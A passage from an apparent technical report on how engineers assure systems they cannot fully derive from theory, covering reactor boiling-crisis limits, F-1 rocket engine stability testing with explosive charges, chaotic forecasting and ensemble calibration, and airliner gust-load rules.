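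The empty space grows quickly with the number of variables. With two variables, tests that filled a circle just touching the sides of a square would cover 79% of the square. With six, the equivalent shape would cover only 8% of its box. Kaizer and colleagues therefore distinguish the application domain from the expected domain, the smaller set of conditions that the plant will probably encounter.

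Reviewers want good test coverage of the conditions in which the fuel is expected to operate, and worry less about unlikely combinations of extreme values. They usually plot the tests for two variables at a time, which takes 15 plots for six variables, and look for gaps. A small gap surrounded by data is generally acceptable. A gap at the edge needs a justification, such as proof that the fuel cannot operate there or that the formula is cautious there. For instance, some formulas predict a critical flux of zero when the water stops moving, which is cautious because still water can carry away a good deal of heat.

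The Commission's staff have no precise rule for how many tests are enough. They compare the density of the data with the density they accepted for models they have already approved, so they depend on those earlier judgements having been sound.

The tests used for validation should also be different from those used to fit the formula. A formula's errors tend to be smaller on the data it was fitted to than on new cases. The staff most often see 70 or 80% of the tests used for fitting and the rest for validation. Kaizer and colleagues estimate that using the same data for both adds 2 to 3% uncertainty, even for a well-formed model.

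### A weak spot inside the approved range

Using a single limit assumes that the formula is about equally accurate everywhere. If it is much less accurate in one region, tests from other regions can hide the problem.

Suppose that 10 of the 200 tests come from a corner with high flow and low pressure, where the crisis occurs on average at 85% of the predicted flux. The other 190 average 100%, and the standard deviation is 0.07 within each group. Together, the 200 tests have a mean of 0.9925 and a standard deviation of about 0.077, which give a limit of about 1.18. That limit covers about 96% of all cases, so it meets the 95% target. In the corner, though, about half the cases would reach the crisis before the DNBR had fallen to 1.18, so if one type of fault always took the reactor there, the limit would protect it from that fault only about half the time.

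Engineers traditionally looked for such regions by plotting the error against one variable at a time. In this example, both plots would mix the ten bad results with good ones, because high flow and low pressure are dangerous only in combination, and tests with just one of them turned out well. Kaizer (2015) demonstrated this weakness by deliberately placing such a region in a model of the critical heat flux. The usual checks missed it, but a new method found it by considering several variables together and testing whether a cluster of bad predictions was likely to be chance.

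The planted region showed only that the old checks could fail. Stronger evidence came when the Commission's reviewers began using a method of this kind on real submissions and found several non-conservative regions that needed further analysis or testing. The method handles up to three variables at once, so it could miss a weakness that depends on four, and reviewers can say only that they have found no obvious bad region.

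Testing more groups of data also produces more false alarms. A statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate, repeated on 14 groups, will more likely than not flag at least one by chance. Kaizer and colleagues advise reviewers to test only groupings that have a reason behind them, such as rods with different patterns of heating along their length. If two groups really differ, the limit should come from the worse one. ABB followed a similar rule and took the highest limit from any of its subsets.

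### Replacing the formula with machine learning

Since a formula does not have to be derived from theory, a trained neural network could replace it. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency has organised an international comparison to find out how well this works.

The data come mostly from plain, evenly heated tubes. *Critical Heat Flux Data Used to Generate the 2006 Groeneveld Lookup Tables* (Groeneveld, 2019) compiles more than 25,000 measurements. Engineers had used them to build a table that gives the critical flux for a given tube width, pressure, flow and steam content. The organisers gave participants 24,579 of these points and kept back another 560 for a blind test. About 250 of the blind points lay outside the range of the public data, most of them because the tubes were wider than 16 millimetres.

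*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 48 models from 31 institutions. Thirty were neural networks, and most of the others combined simple decision trees. On the public data, the best models had a fifth to a third of the look-up table's error. On blind points within the range of that data, they had a third to a half. Outside that range the models did much worse, as the organisers had expected, though some still extrapolated reasonably well. For the wide tubes, the best had about half the table's error. For the fastest flows, the table could not be used for comparison.

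The organisers also requested a series of predictions from each model in which only one variable changed. The models mostly agreed where measurements existed but differed widely where there were none, even inside the public range. An engineer who had only the average blind error would not know which of those predictions to believe.

Le Corre and colleagues have a partial answer to the jelly-bean problem. They draw the tightest envelope without inward curves around the tested points in all five dimensions, then measure how far it must stretch to include a new point. If it doesn't have to stretch, they count the prediction as interpolation. This excludes the empty corners of the box, but the envelope can still contain gaps where nothing was tested.

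Engineers can set a smaller margin when a formula only has to cover a narrow domain. *Learning Complex Physical Regimes via Coverage-oriented Uncertainty Quantification* (Cazzola, Ghione and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical error on the benchmark data of 36% for the look-up table and about 12% for an earlier machine-learned model. If those errors followed a bell curve with a mean ratio of 1.00, the limits would be about 2.45 and 1.25. ABB achieved 1.13 with a conventional formula, partly because the formula covered a few fuel designs at high pressure, while the benchmark spans pressures from 1 to almost 200 atmospheres. Cazzola and colleagues also note that the scatter differs greatly between the two kinds of crisis, bubble crowding and the drying of a film. They train networks to estimate a separate uncertainty for each set of conditions, which would let engineers keep a larger margin where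 the data are noisier.

None of the benchmark models is ready for use in licensing a reactor core. A fuel assembly has spacer grids, neighbouring rods and uneven heating, which the organisers left for a second phase.

Kaizer's *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited* has since proposed a common standard for physics-based and data-driven models, with the same kinds of evidence required for both. It treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which "more information is known than the current data reveals". Physics is useful because it can rule out some behaviour between and beyond the tests. An engineer who knows that mass is conserved, for instance, doesn't need an experiment at every flow rate to confirm it. Without such knowledge, engineers have to space the tests more closely and use the model nearer to the tested conditions.

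This is strong evidence that engineers can assure a system without deriving its behaviour from theory, but the critical heat flux is a favourable case because it depends mainly on five to ten quantities that engineers can measure or calculate, and it usually changes smoothly as they change. Kaizer limits the proposal to models that predict physical values. A later section tries to extend it to a language model.

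### When engineers use a fixed factor instead

Many engineers set a margin without measuring scatter. The US airliner rules in Part 25 generally require the structure to withstand, for at least three seconds, 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. If the greatest load expected on a wing is 100 tonnes, the wing must therefore hold 150 tonnes. The factor dates from the 1930s, and the main evidence for it is the record of the aircraft built with it.

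The probability of failure with a safety factor of 1.5 depends on how much strength varies from one wing to the next. Suppose the average wing fails at 1.5 times the greatest expected load. If the standard deviation of wing strength is 5% of the average, a wing too weak for the expected load would be almost seven standard deviations below average, which is extraordinarily unlikely. If the standard deviation is 20%, about one wing in twenty would be too weak. The rule works because manufacturers control their materials and workmanship closely enough to keep the variation small.

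A fixed factor also covers errors that don't show up in the scatter of test results. If the greatest load is 20% higher than the designer estimated, a wing built with a factor of 1.5 still has a factor of 1.25. An error of that size shared by all the reactor tests would exceed the margin provided by the limit of 1.15. Reactor engineers could also use 1.5, but the hottest rod could then give off only 67% of the predicted critical flux instead of 87%, a loss of almost a quarter of its heat. They take on the work of validation partly to avoid that loss.

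They also keep a margin that the calculation leaves out. The limit guards against the start of the boiling crisis, but a rod that briefly passes that point may suffer no damage. *Investigating Post-CHF Heat Transfer Behavior During Dryout and Rewet Cycles* (Moon, Allar and Duarte) describes discussions about using some of this margin for new fuels that tolerate heat better. The limit would then depend on how hot the cladding becomes and for how long. Before regulators could adopt such a limit, engineers would have to reduce the large uncertainties about how heat leaves a rod once the crisis has begun.

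## Disturbing the system on purpose: combustion instability in rocket engines

Reactor operators protect the fuel by keeping the hottest rod far enough from the boiling crisis, but distance from a limit does not protect a large rocket engine in the same way. The engine can run smoothly at its rated pressure for minutes, then oscillate violently after a brief shock, with no change in its settings. Engineers therefore need to know whether the oscillation will die out. They could not calculate this for the engines that launched astronauts to the Moon, so they set off small explosive charges inside them and timed how long the oscillation lasted.

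### How burning fuel amplifies a sound wave

The injector, a metal plate at the top of a rocket's combustion chamber, sprays fuel and liquid oxygen into the chamber through many small holes. Burning makes noise, and the sound waves bounce between the chamber walls. A passing wave squeezes the gas and moves the sprays, which changes how fast the fuel burns. Faster burning raises the pressure, which can strengthen the wave.

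Whether this happens depends on timing. The nineteenth-century physicist Lord Rayleigh found that heat added to a sound wave strengthens it when the pressure is high and weakens it when the pressure is low. Someone pushing a child on a swing has to time the pushes for the same reason. To apply Rayleigh's criterion, engineers multiply the fluctuation in pressure by the fluctuation in heat release at each moment, then add up the products over a cycle. If the total is positive, the two fluctuations amplify each other, according to *Data-driven identification of the critical transition to thermoacoustic instability* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The wave grows if this gain exceeds the energy it loses at the walls and through the nozzle, and stops growing when the losses equal the gain.

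Suppose the pressure oscillates 500 times a second, so each cycle takes 2 milliseconds. After each pressure peak, there is a delay before the burning releases extra heat. If the delay is 2 milliseconds, the heat arrives with the next peak and strengthens the wave. If it is 1 millisecond, the heat arrives when the pressure is lowest and weakens the wave. For smooth waves, the effect is proportional to the cosine of 360° × (delay/2 ms), which is +1 for a delay of 2 milliseconds, −1 for 1 millisecond and 0 for half a millisecond. An engineer would have to know the delay to a fraction of a millisecond to predict stability.

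That delay depends on everything that happens to the fuel between the hole and the flame. Jets of liquid collide, spread into fans and break into droplets, which evaporate, mix with turbulent gas and burn. Oefelein and Yang (1993), in *Comprehensive Review of Liquid-Propellant Combustion Instabilities in F-1 Engines*, point out that these processes strongly affect one another and happen on very different scales of time and length. An error in droplet size alone may lead an engineer to predict the wrong sign for the effect.

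The oscillation can also become destructive quickly. Yu, O'Hara and colleagues (2011), in *Integrated Method for Combustion Stability Prediction*, measured one in a small test chamber that grew at a rate of 145 per second, doubling about every 5 milliseconds. According to Trotta (2023), in *Aeroacoustic modeling of a LOX/CH4 rocket engine*, an instability can multiply the heat flow into the engine's walls by two to ten, and engines have sometimes failed within a second.

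### Stopping the F-1 from starting its own oscillations

Five F-1 engines powered the first stage of the Saturn V Moon rocket. Each burned about 2.5 tonnes of kerosene and liquid oxygen a second, fed through an injector a metre across. Oefelein and Yang compiled the test records from the F-1's development.

The manufacturer, Rocketdyne, based its early injectors on a smaller engine. Between January 1959 and May 1960 it ran 44 tests of full-scale injectors, and in 20 of them the engine went unstable without any deliberate disturbance. The pressure oscillations were well over 100% of the average chamber pressure, and the injector face burned every time. After further failures, Rocketdyne and NASA began Project First in October 1962. By September 1966 the programme had run about 2,000 of the roughly 3,200 full-scale tests in the engine's development, using 14 injection patterns and 15 layouts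 of baffles, the metal walls that stand out from the injector face and divide the space next to it into compartments.

The programme started from the three most promising injectors. All three started oscillating on their own and continued until the operators cut off the propellant. The main oscillation was a pressure peak that travelled round the chamber about 500 times a second. Its amplitude was about 150% of the average pressure in the injector without baffles and about 65% in a nearly identical one with baffles. The baffled version became unstable more often but was less likely to wreck the engine, and the engineers eventually chose it.

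The engineers first suspected that pressure waves were travelling back into the propellant passages and making the flow pulsate. They fitted small dams, inserts and flow diverters to block these paths. The changes greatly reduced the number of spontaneous instabilities and eventually eliminated them in the baffled injector, but none of the changes helped the engine recover from a large disturbance.

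### What the explosive charge revealed

To create a large disturbance, the engineers mounted a charge of 13.5 grains of powder, less than a gram, on the side of the chamber. They detonated it within about a second of the engine reaching full power. The pressure jumped by about 100% of the chamber average, which in the F-1 was about 77 atmospheres. They measured how long the oscillations took to die away. This gave a stability rating, a measure of how a system recovers from a disturbance of known size.

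By June 1963 the engineers had settled on an injector for the preliminary flight rating tests. It ran for a total of 11,040 seconds, or about three hours, without a self-triggered instability. That is more than seventy times as long as an F-1 burned on a flight. But when the engineers set off charges to disturb the combustion, the engine did not recover reliably, a problem its running record would not have revealed. In tests of an injector with the same design, recovery took 183 milliseconds on average, but individual times ranged from 10 to 530.

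A ball resting in a hollow helps explain how both results were possible. If the ball stays put all day in a light breeze, an observer learns that the breeze is too weak to move it out. The hollow might be deep, or so shallow that one kick would send the ball down the hill. In the F-1, the ordinary roughness of combustion was the breeze, and another 11,040 quiet seconds would have shown little about how the engine would respond to a kick. A surge in the propellant supply might provide that kick in flight, and the explosive charge let the engineers test the engine's response on the ground.

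Engineers still assess the two properties separately. For example, NASA's *Techniques for Liquid Rocket Combustion Spontaneous Stability and Rough Combustion Assessments* compares measurements from several test programmes with thresholds for spontaneous stability, which engineers can assess without an explosive charge.

### Using partial theory to choose the next experiment

The engineers could not predict the recovery time from theory, but theory helped them decide what to change. Experiments at Princeton University had shown that a spinning wave could sustain itself if most of the burning happened close to the injector. Oxygen vapour is unevenly spread there, so when the wave pushes the fuel and oxygen sprays sideways, the rate of burning changes. Further down the chamber the vapour is more even, and the same push has less effect. The engineers therefore looked for ways to make the fuel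 burn later.

The engineers first enlarged the fuel holes while keeping the total flow the same. The fuel came out more slowly and in larger droplets, which took longer to evaporate. Next they reduced the angle at which pairs of fuel jets met, so the fuel jets collided further from the injector than the oxygen jets did. The largest later gain came from changing the oxygen jets next to the baffles that ran outward from the centre. Tilting these jets away from the baffles reduced burning in a confined space where waves grew easily. Oefelein and Yang call this the factor most responsible for the excellent stability of the flight-rating injector, the version that followed the preliminary one.

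| Change | Recovery time before | Recovery time after |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel holes enlarged from 4.22 to 5.79 mm | no recovery | 183 ms on average |
| Fuel jets slowed further and made to meet further from the injector | 183 ms on average | 27 ms on average |
| Oxygen jets tilted away from the baffles | about 60 ms | under 13 ms |
| Jets near the chamber wall removed (rejected) | 165 ms on average | 7 ms on average |

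The rows come from different injectors, so the improvements cannot be added together. The engineers rejected the last change because it wasted too much fuel. Stability and efficiency often conflicted, because an injector that burns fuel quickly and completely also tends to release more heat close to its face.

The records also differ on how quickly the flight-rating injector recovered. Oefelein and Yang report recovery in under 13 milliseconds after the tilting, but their specifications for the finished injector give an average of 46 milliseconds over seven tests. The figures may differ because some leave out the repeated pressure surges that sometimes followed a charge. These surges could restart the oscillation after it had almost died away. For the preliminary injector, the average was 108 milliseconds in the specifications but 16 in a series that ignored surges.

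The likely cause of the surges was the film of fuel that cooled the chamber wall. The blast threw pockets of this fuel into the flame, and each surge disturbed the film again. Reducing the film from 10.9% to 4.6% of the fuel made surges much less common and improved efficiency.

Simple acoustics was more useful for predicting frequencies. The frequency of the lowest spinning wave in a cylinder is about 0.586 times the speed of sound divided by the diameter. If sound travels through the hot gas at about 1,200 metres per second and the chamber is 1 metre wide, this gives about 700 Hz. The engineers measured about 540 Hz without baffles and 440 Hz with them. The frequency is lower in a real chamber because sound travels more slowly in the cooler gas near the injector, and baffles lower it further by forcing the moving gas to take a longer path. The engineers could use the estimate to identify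 the type of wave, but not to predict whether it would grow.

The engineers had even less guidance about the baffles. Injectors without baffles never recovered from a charge, whatever the injection pattern. The engineers tried layouts with between 4 and 53 compartments but found no consistent link between the number of compartments and the recovery time. One idea was that baffles absorbed energy from the wave, and another was that they sheltered small regions of slow-moving gas that kept the main flame alight. The engineers could use baffles without settling how they worked, because they could test each layout.

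Extrapolation from earlier tests sometimes worked reasonably well. Tests with oxygen entering at 42 and 52 metres per second suggested that at speeds above 61 metres per second, recovery would consistently take less than 10 milliseconds. At 68.5 metres per second, the engine recovered from six charges in 14 milliseconds or less, so the trend was right but the estimate was a little optimistic. The extra speed also reduced efficiency and required much more pressure to drive the oxygen through the injector.

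### The 45-millisecond limit and the conditions around it

For the final version, the engineers set a recovery limit of 45 milliseconds, or about 22 cycles of a 500 Hz oscillation. Oefelein and Yang give no confidence level for this limit, so it is not comparable to the 95/95 limit for reactor fuel. It was a practical test that the engine had to pass repeatedly. The injector completed its stability demonstrations by November 1965, and NASA had fully qualified the engine for crewed missions by September 1966.

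An engine's pressure and mixture can drift from their rated settings, so the engineers ran a limits study in which they set off charges at a range of chamber pressures and oxygen-to-fuel ratios. The pressures corresponded to thrusts from 79% to 119% of the rated value. The engine recovered fastest at the rated pressure and mixture, where it would spend most of its time. Small surges became more common at low thrust and less common at high thrust.

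This study gave the stability rating an application domain, but the domain was thinly tested. Oefelein and Yang plot 14 recovery times against mixture and 20 against pressure, in separate graphs. As with the boiling formulas, such graphs could fail to show a weak spot where mixture and pressure are both far from their rated values.

The rating also applied only to the design that the engineers had tested. In one experimental injector, they varied the hole sizes across the face to spread the propellants more evenly. It was more efficient than the flight-rating injector (92.9% compared with 91.2%), but in its third test a charge set off an oscillation that continued until the engine shut down. The final injector also used varied hole sizes, in a different arrangement, and it recovered well, so no rule about hole sizes would have predicted which design would recover.

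One oscillation remained, a faint, steady "buzz" at 500 Hz that the changes to the oxygen jets had introduced and that started by itself. It had about the same frequency as the destructive spinning wave, so the engineers first treated it as a weak form of that wave. But longer baffles, which reduced the spinning wave's amplitude, had little effect on the buzz. The engineers then added 270 small dividers to the oxygen passages, which weakened the buzz but did not remove it. Another theory was that the oxygen evaporated too fast for hot gas to circulate steadily between the jets. To test this, they drilled 146 extra pairs of holes that mixed fuel and oxygen directly, and the buzz again weakened but did not disappear.

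Engineers never fully explained the buzz. It rarely grew and seldom did any damage, but in poorly damped engines it could trigger the destructive wave. They could tolerate it in the F-1 only because tests with explosive charges had shown that the engine could damp much larger disturbances. The qualified engine went through 703 full-thrust tests totaling 61,564 seconds, and 65 F-1s then flew on 13 Saturn Vs without combustion instability. How strong this evidence is statistically depends on a calculation later in the report.

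### Disturbances that nobody applied

A stability rating shows how an engine responds to disturbances like the one used in the test. Combs, Hoehn and Webb compared three ways to disturb a small engine in a study for the US Air Force, *Combustion Stability Rating Techniques* (1966). The engine burned different propellants from the F-1. They exploded bombs inside the chamber, fired blasts through its wall from "pulse guns", and blew in jets of inert gas. The bombs and guns started pressure oscillations, but the gas jets did not. An engineer who had used only gas jets might have concluded that the engine was very stable. Stress tests of AI models raise the same problem.

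Whether an engine recovered from the bombs and pulse guns also appeared to be random. The size of the charge predicted the height of the first pressure wave, but neither predicted whether the engine would recover. A single recovery is therefore weak evidence that the engine would recover again, even from a blast of the same size. Combs and colleagues recommended using bombs and pulse guns together because they disturb the gas in different ways.

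Engineers can also disturb an engine gradually. They had often tested hydrogen engines by cooling the fuel until the engine became unstable, then treating the difference between that temperature and the normal one as a safety margin. Jensen, Dodson and Claflin (1989), in *LOX/Hydrocarbon Combustion Instability Investigation*, tried this with methane. In three tests the engine became unstable when the fuel had cooled to between −33 and −36°C. These temperatures are so close that they might mark a reliable limit, above which the engine is stable.

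In five other tests, with warmer fuel, the engine became unstable without being disturbed, and it failed to recover from two of three bombs. The spontaneous oscillations were spinning waves like the F-1's, whereas the oscillation in the cooling tests was of a different kind, at about 14,000 Hz. The engine recovered in the bomb test with the coldest fuel, although the mixture also differed in that test. Cooling the fuel had measured the margin against one instability but had not revealed another with a smaller margin.

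Ground tests can miss instabilities that flight sets off. Xu and colleagues describe solid-fuel rocket motors that were stable in every ground test but became unstable in the air, possibly because of acceleration. To reproduce that acceleration, engineers mount the motor on a sled and drive it along a rail. Testing an engine on a stand can also miss problems that involve the rest of the vehicle. On the uncrewed Apollo 6 flight in April 1968, the Saturn V shook lengthwise about five times a second because the structure, the propellant lines and the engines were reinforcing one another's vibrations. This "pogo" oscillation was not a combustion instability, and setting off a charge in a single F-1 engine on a test stand could not have revealed it. Engineers fixed it by putting helium into the oxygen lines to cushion the pressure changes.

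### Whether engineers still need full-scale tests

Computers have become far more powerful since Project First, but simulating a large rocket engine in detail is still infeasible. *Component-Based Reduced-Order Modeling Framework for Rocket Combustion Dynamics in Multi-Injector Configurations* (Gatza and Huang, 2026) estimates that simulating an engine with hundreds of injectors would take more than 10 billion processor-hours. A machine with a million processor cores would need about 14 months for one run, and a designer would want to compare many designs.

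Gatza and Huang instead train a simplified model of each kind of injector and of the nozzle, then connect the models to represent the whole engine. In a seven-injector combustor, the connected models reproduced how the oscillations changed with the flow and the shape of the chamber. An engine with hundreds of injectors would be a much harder test. *Data-driven stability analysis in a multi-element supercritical Liquid Oxygen-methane combustor* (Bhattacharya, Sharma and De, 2025) uses machine learning to classify conditions as stable or unstable from a small amount of simulation data, which also saves computing time. This method still relies on the simulation matching what happens in a real engine.

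Yu and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect a simulation to give the correct amplitude or growth rate of an instability, and judged theirs by whether it predicted the right trends. Trotta calculated the frequencies of a German methane engine to within 5% of those measured in two firings, but the model left out the changes in heat release that drive an instability. Such a model can improve on the simple 700 Hz estimate for the F-1, but cannot replace the explosive charge test. A 2025 review, *Physics-informed machine learning for combustion*, still describes predicting these instabilities as challenging, even though researchers have begun to build conservation laws into neural networks.

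Testing small copies of an engine is cheaper, but a copy can be stable when the full-size engine is not. A narrower chamber has higher sound frequencies, so a delay that damps the wave in the copy may amplify it in the full-size engine. Trotta also notes that scaled-down engines often release less power for their volume, which makes them less prone to instability.

Another approach is to watch for signs of trouble while an engine runs. Radhakrishnan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Early warning signals for primary and secondary bifurcation to oscillatory instabilities*, gradually enriched the fuel in a laboratory combustor with 16 burners. The pressure fluctuations were at first irregular and about 10 pascals, then became a regular oscillation of about 100 pascals, and finally jumped to about 1,000. Autocorrelation, a common warning sign, measures how closely each pressure reading resembles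 the one before. It rose before the first change but then stayed close to its maximum, so it gave no warning of the more dangerous jump.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues propose a measure that can warn of both changes, based on how strongly one frequency dominates the others. Users have to choose its sensitivity, and a setting that works on one combustor may not suit another. Such warnings are most useful when an engine drifts slowly towards instability, and would not help much against a sudden shock like the F-1's charge.

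Hydrogen jet engines show why past experience may not be enough either. Hydrogen burns up to six times faster than kerosene, so its flame is shorter and the instabilities usually have higher frequencies. Nicolas Noiray of ETH Zurich wrote in Aerospace Testing International in June 2025 that engineers could develop these engines only through physical testing because simulations were "not yet reliable enough". Noiray runs a laboratory that does such tests, but the rocket researchers' accounts of their simulations support his conclusion.

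Rocket engineers have continued to use explosive charges. NASA's J-2X, a hydrogen engine for a rocket's upper stage, went through 46 tests on three development engines between 2011 and 2014. According to Kenny, Hinerman and Scholten, engineers checked its stability mainly by setting off a bomb in the combustion chamber and seeing how the engine responded. Full-scale testing is expensive, and problems often appear after most of the design is finished. Tory Bruno, then head of the launch company United Launch Alliance, said in 2017 that engineers could try every familiar remedy and "nine months later you're still stuck" (quoted in Trotta).

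The US Space Force nevertheless sponsored a new testing standard, the Aerospace Corporation's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (2025). According to Mobility Engineering's summary, which has the same title, the standard combines analysis and testing to qualify a design and to check the workmanship of each engine that will fly. The tests should use hardware like that on the rocket and include the worst conditions engineers expect, so that, ideally, no engine experiences any set of conditions for the first time in flight.

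## Designing for chaotic systems by their statistics

Engineers can run a rocket engine on a test stand through most of the conditions it will meet in flight, but they can't do the same for an airliner in rough air, because no two gusts are alike and nobody can forecast which ones a wing will meet in thirty years of service. They design the airliner for the strongest gusts they expect and for how often gusts of each strength occur. The same approach works for many chaotic systems. Nobody can forecast the exact path of such a system for long, just as nobody can forecast for long where the balls will go after the opening break in pool.

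### Exact laws without a predictable path

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz (1963), in *Deterministic Nonperiodic Flow*, reduced the circulation of a fluid heated from below to three equations:

rate of change of X = 10 × (Y − X)

rate of change of Y = 28X − Y − XZ

rate of change of Z = XY − (8/3)Z

X is the strength and direction of the circulation, Y is the temperature difference between the rising and sinking fluid, and Z is how far the temperature departs from an even change with height. The equations contain no randomness, so the same starting values always give the same path. Lorenz computed one path for 6,000 steps, at about a second per step. The circulation repeatedly strengthened and weakened, and it reversed direction sometimes after one such swing and sometimes after two, three or more, in no regular order.

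To find out why, Lorenz plotted each peak in Z against the next one and saw that each peak almost exactly determined its successor. He then simplified the relation to a rule for numbers between 0 and 1. The rule doubles the number and, if the number was above a half, subtracts the result from 2. Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.4, 0.8 and so on. Starting from 0.201, it gives 0.402, 0.804, 0.392 and 0.784. The gap doubles at every step, and after eight steps the two sequences have reached 0.8 and 0.544.

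Lorenz had strong numerical evidence, but no proof, that the full equations have the same instability. He also gave an argument about the weather that needs no equations. Suppose the weather on two dates was so similar that no instrument could tell them apart, but different weather followed each. Any forecasting method would have made the same forecast both times, so it must have been wrong at least once.

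### How long a forecast stays useful

In a chaotic system, a small error grows roughly exponentially. The average growth rate is the Lyapunov exponent, L. An initial error *d* becomes about *d* × e^(Lt) after time *t*. Setting this equal to D, the largest error the user can tolerate, gives the predictability horizon, the time after which the forecast is useless:

T = (1/L) × ln(D/d)

For Lorenz's equations, L is about 0.906. If the initial error is 0.000001 and the user can tolerate an error of 1, the horizon is ln(1,000,000)/0.906, or about 15 time units. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately adds only ln(1,000)/0.906, or about 7.6 units, so the user would need measurements a million times more accurate to double the horizon.

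Lorenz could not tell whether the horizon for the atmosphere was a few days or a few centuries. *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), puts it at about two weeks, after which most of the information in the starting state is gone. The formula is only a rough guide to the weather, because errors in small eddies grow much faster than errors in large storms. Forecasts do improve, but slowly. Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts*, found that the best machine-learning forecasts of conditions high in the atmosphere stayed accurate for about eight hours longer than ECMWF's physics-based forecast.

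### What remains predictable

It may be possible to prove that a system's path stays within bounds even when nobody can forecast the path. Lorenz showed that once the motion in systems like this becomes strong enough, friction and heat loss remove energy faster than the heating supplies it. For the three equations above, this implies that X eventually stays between −40 and 40 and Z below 78. The bound on Z is loose, since Z peaked at about 48 in Lorenz's run, but it covers every possible path.

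Frequencies can also be stable. Once reversals had begun in Lorenz's run, the circulation changed direction after 28 of 57 peaks. The simplified rule implies that, for almost any starting number, the long-run frequency of reversals is one half per peak. An engineer estimating how quickly reversals would wear out a part could use that frequency without knowing when any of them would happen.

Bounds and long-run frequencies are enough for many designs, but the operators of a port that may have to close for a storm need to know this week's risk.

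### Making an ensemble and checking it

Forecasters estimate that risk with an ensemble, a set of forecasts that start from slightly different conditions. ECMWF runs 50 altered forecasts and one unaltered control. To create the starting points, it repeats its estimate of the current atmosphere with small changes that represent errors in the observations, then adds disturbances that grow quickly. During each forecast, it also varies uncertain numbers in the formulas for clouds and other processes too small for its 9-kilometre grid.

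If 15 of the 50 forecasts bring a tropical cyclone within 120 kilometres of a port in the next ten days, the strike probability for that port is 30%. Strike probabilities are well calibrated if a cyclone comes that close in about 30% of the cases where the forecast was 30%. Forecasters check this over many cases, because a single case can't show it.

The usual check compares the ensemble's spread (the standard deviation of its members) with the typical error of their average. The two should match, because the real weather should look like one more member of the ensemble. Suppose the spread in temperature is 1.5°C but the typical error is 2°C. If the errors follow a bell curve, a range meant to contain 95% of outcomes will contain only about 86%.

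An ensemble's spread can match its error on average even if it is wrong from day to day. If the spread were the same every day, it would be too large in settled weather and too small before a storm. Forecasters therefore sort their forecasts by spread, divide them into equal groups and compare spread with error in each group. Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's ensemble did only moderately well on this test one day ahead but generally well at six days. In the winter of 2024–25, average spread and error matched very well for the large-scale pressure pattern about 5.5 kilometres up. For temperature at about 1.5 kilometres, the spread was too small, and the shortfall had grown since earlier winters.

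Forecasters also use the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises both error and unsuitable spread. To calculate it, they take the average distance between the members and the outcome, then subtract half the average distance between members, including each member's zero distance from itself. Lower scores are better. If two members predict 10°C and 14°C and the temperature is 12°C, the score is 2 − 1, or 1. Two members that both predict 14°C score 2, and members at 4°C and 20°C score 4.

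A better score doesn't guarantee that every member is realistic. In November 2024, an ECMWF upgrade increased the spread of winds near the ground and improved the scores, but some members became rather extreme. ECMWF reduced the spread again in May 2026. *IFS Cycle 50r1 and AIFS v2* (Chevallier, Clare and Lang, 2026) reports that in tests before the change took effect, scores for wind and precipitation worsened by 1 to 3%, partly because of the smaller spread. ECMWF accepted this loss as part of an upgrade that improved other forecasts.

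### Ensembles from a trained network

Since July 2025, ECMWF has also run AIFS ENS, an ensemble that uses a neural network trained mostly on past weather. Many earlier networks learned to minimise the average squared error. This favours smooth forecasts, because it penalises a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place twice, where the storm was predicted and where it occurred. Smooth forecasts are also too similar to one another to make a good ensemble. Dueben, Hahner and colleagues (2024) instead trained a network on a version of the continuous ranked probability score, adding random noise so that each run gives a different forecast.

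Haiden and Chevallier's *Forecast performance 2025* reports that the network's errors several days ahead are typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based forecasts. But the network generally makes tropical cyclones too weak, and its ensemble has too much spread for several quantities. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* gives a likely reason for the excess spread: the centre gives the network the same starting disturbances as the physics-based ensemble, which has larger errors. The designers may be able to correct this by comparing the spread with the error and adjusting the size of the disturbances, even though nobody can derive the right size from the network's weights.

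### Designing a wing for gusts nobody can forecast

An aircraft designer has to allow for gusts that the aircraft may meet decades later, far beyond the range of any forecast. An upward gust changes the angle at which air meets the wing, so the lift suddenly increases and the wing bends. Researchers fitted airliners with recorders that measured acceleration, calculated the gusts that had caused the accelerations, and counted how often gusts of each strength occurred. Regulators used records of this kind to set the gust conditions that aircraft must be designed to withstand.

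eCFR's *Gust and turbulence loads*, the US government's online text of section 25.341 of the airliner rules, requires two kinds of calculation. In one, the aircraft flies through a single smooth gust that rises to a peak and falls away again:

gust speed = (peak speed/2) × (1 − cos(πs/H))

Here *s* is the distance flown into the gust and H is the distance to its peak. At normal operating speeds, the reference peak is 56 feet per second (17 metres per second) at sea level and 44 feet per second at 15,000 feet, and it continues to fall at higher altitudes. These speeds include an adjustment for air density.

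Designers have to try values of H from 30 to 350 feet, because a gust does the most damage when its timing matches the natural bending of the structure. A gust's peak speed is proportional to the sixth root of H, so shorter gusts have lower peaks. At 15,000 feet, before a further reduction that depends on the aircraft, the peak is 44 feet per second when H is 350 feet and about 29 when H is 30 feet.

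The other calculation covers continuous turbulence. It uses a spectrum, a curve that describes how much of the gusts' energy comes from long waves and how much from short ones. Engineers calculate how strongly each part of the aircraft responds to each wavelength, then combine the responses into a single number, A, the typical extra load per unit of gust speed. The design load is:

load = steady load ± A × turbulence intensity

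Suppose the steady load on a wing is 100 tonnes and A is 0.8 tonnes per foot per second. Above 24,000 feet, the reference intensity is 79 feet per second, so without any reduction the extra load is about 63 tonnes. The designer has to allow for loads from 37 to 163 tonnes. With the usual safety factor of 1.5, the wing must withstand about 245 tonnes.

eCFR also gives a method for aircraft whose response is not proportional to the gusts, for instance because an automatic system moves the controls. It assumes turbulence with a typical speed of 40% of the design intensity. For an ordinary aircraft in that turbulence, the design load is 2.5 standard deviations from the steady load. If the loads follow a bell curve, they exceed the upper limit about 0.6% of the time, and only in turbulence severe enough to be rare.

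### Extremes rarer than the record

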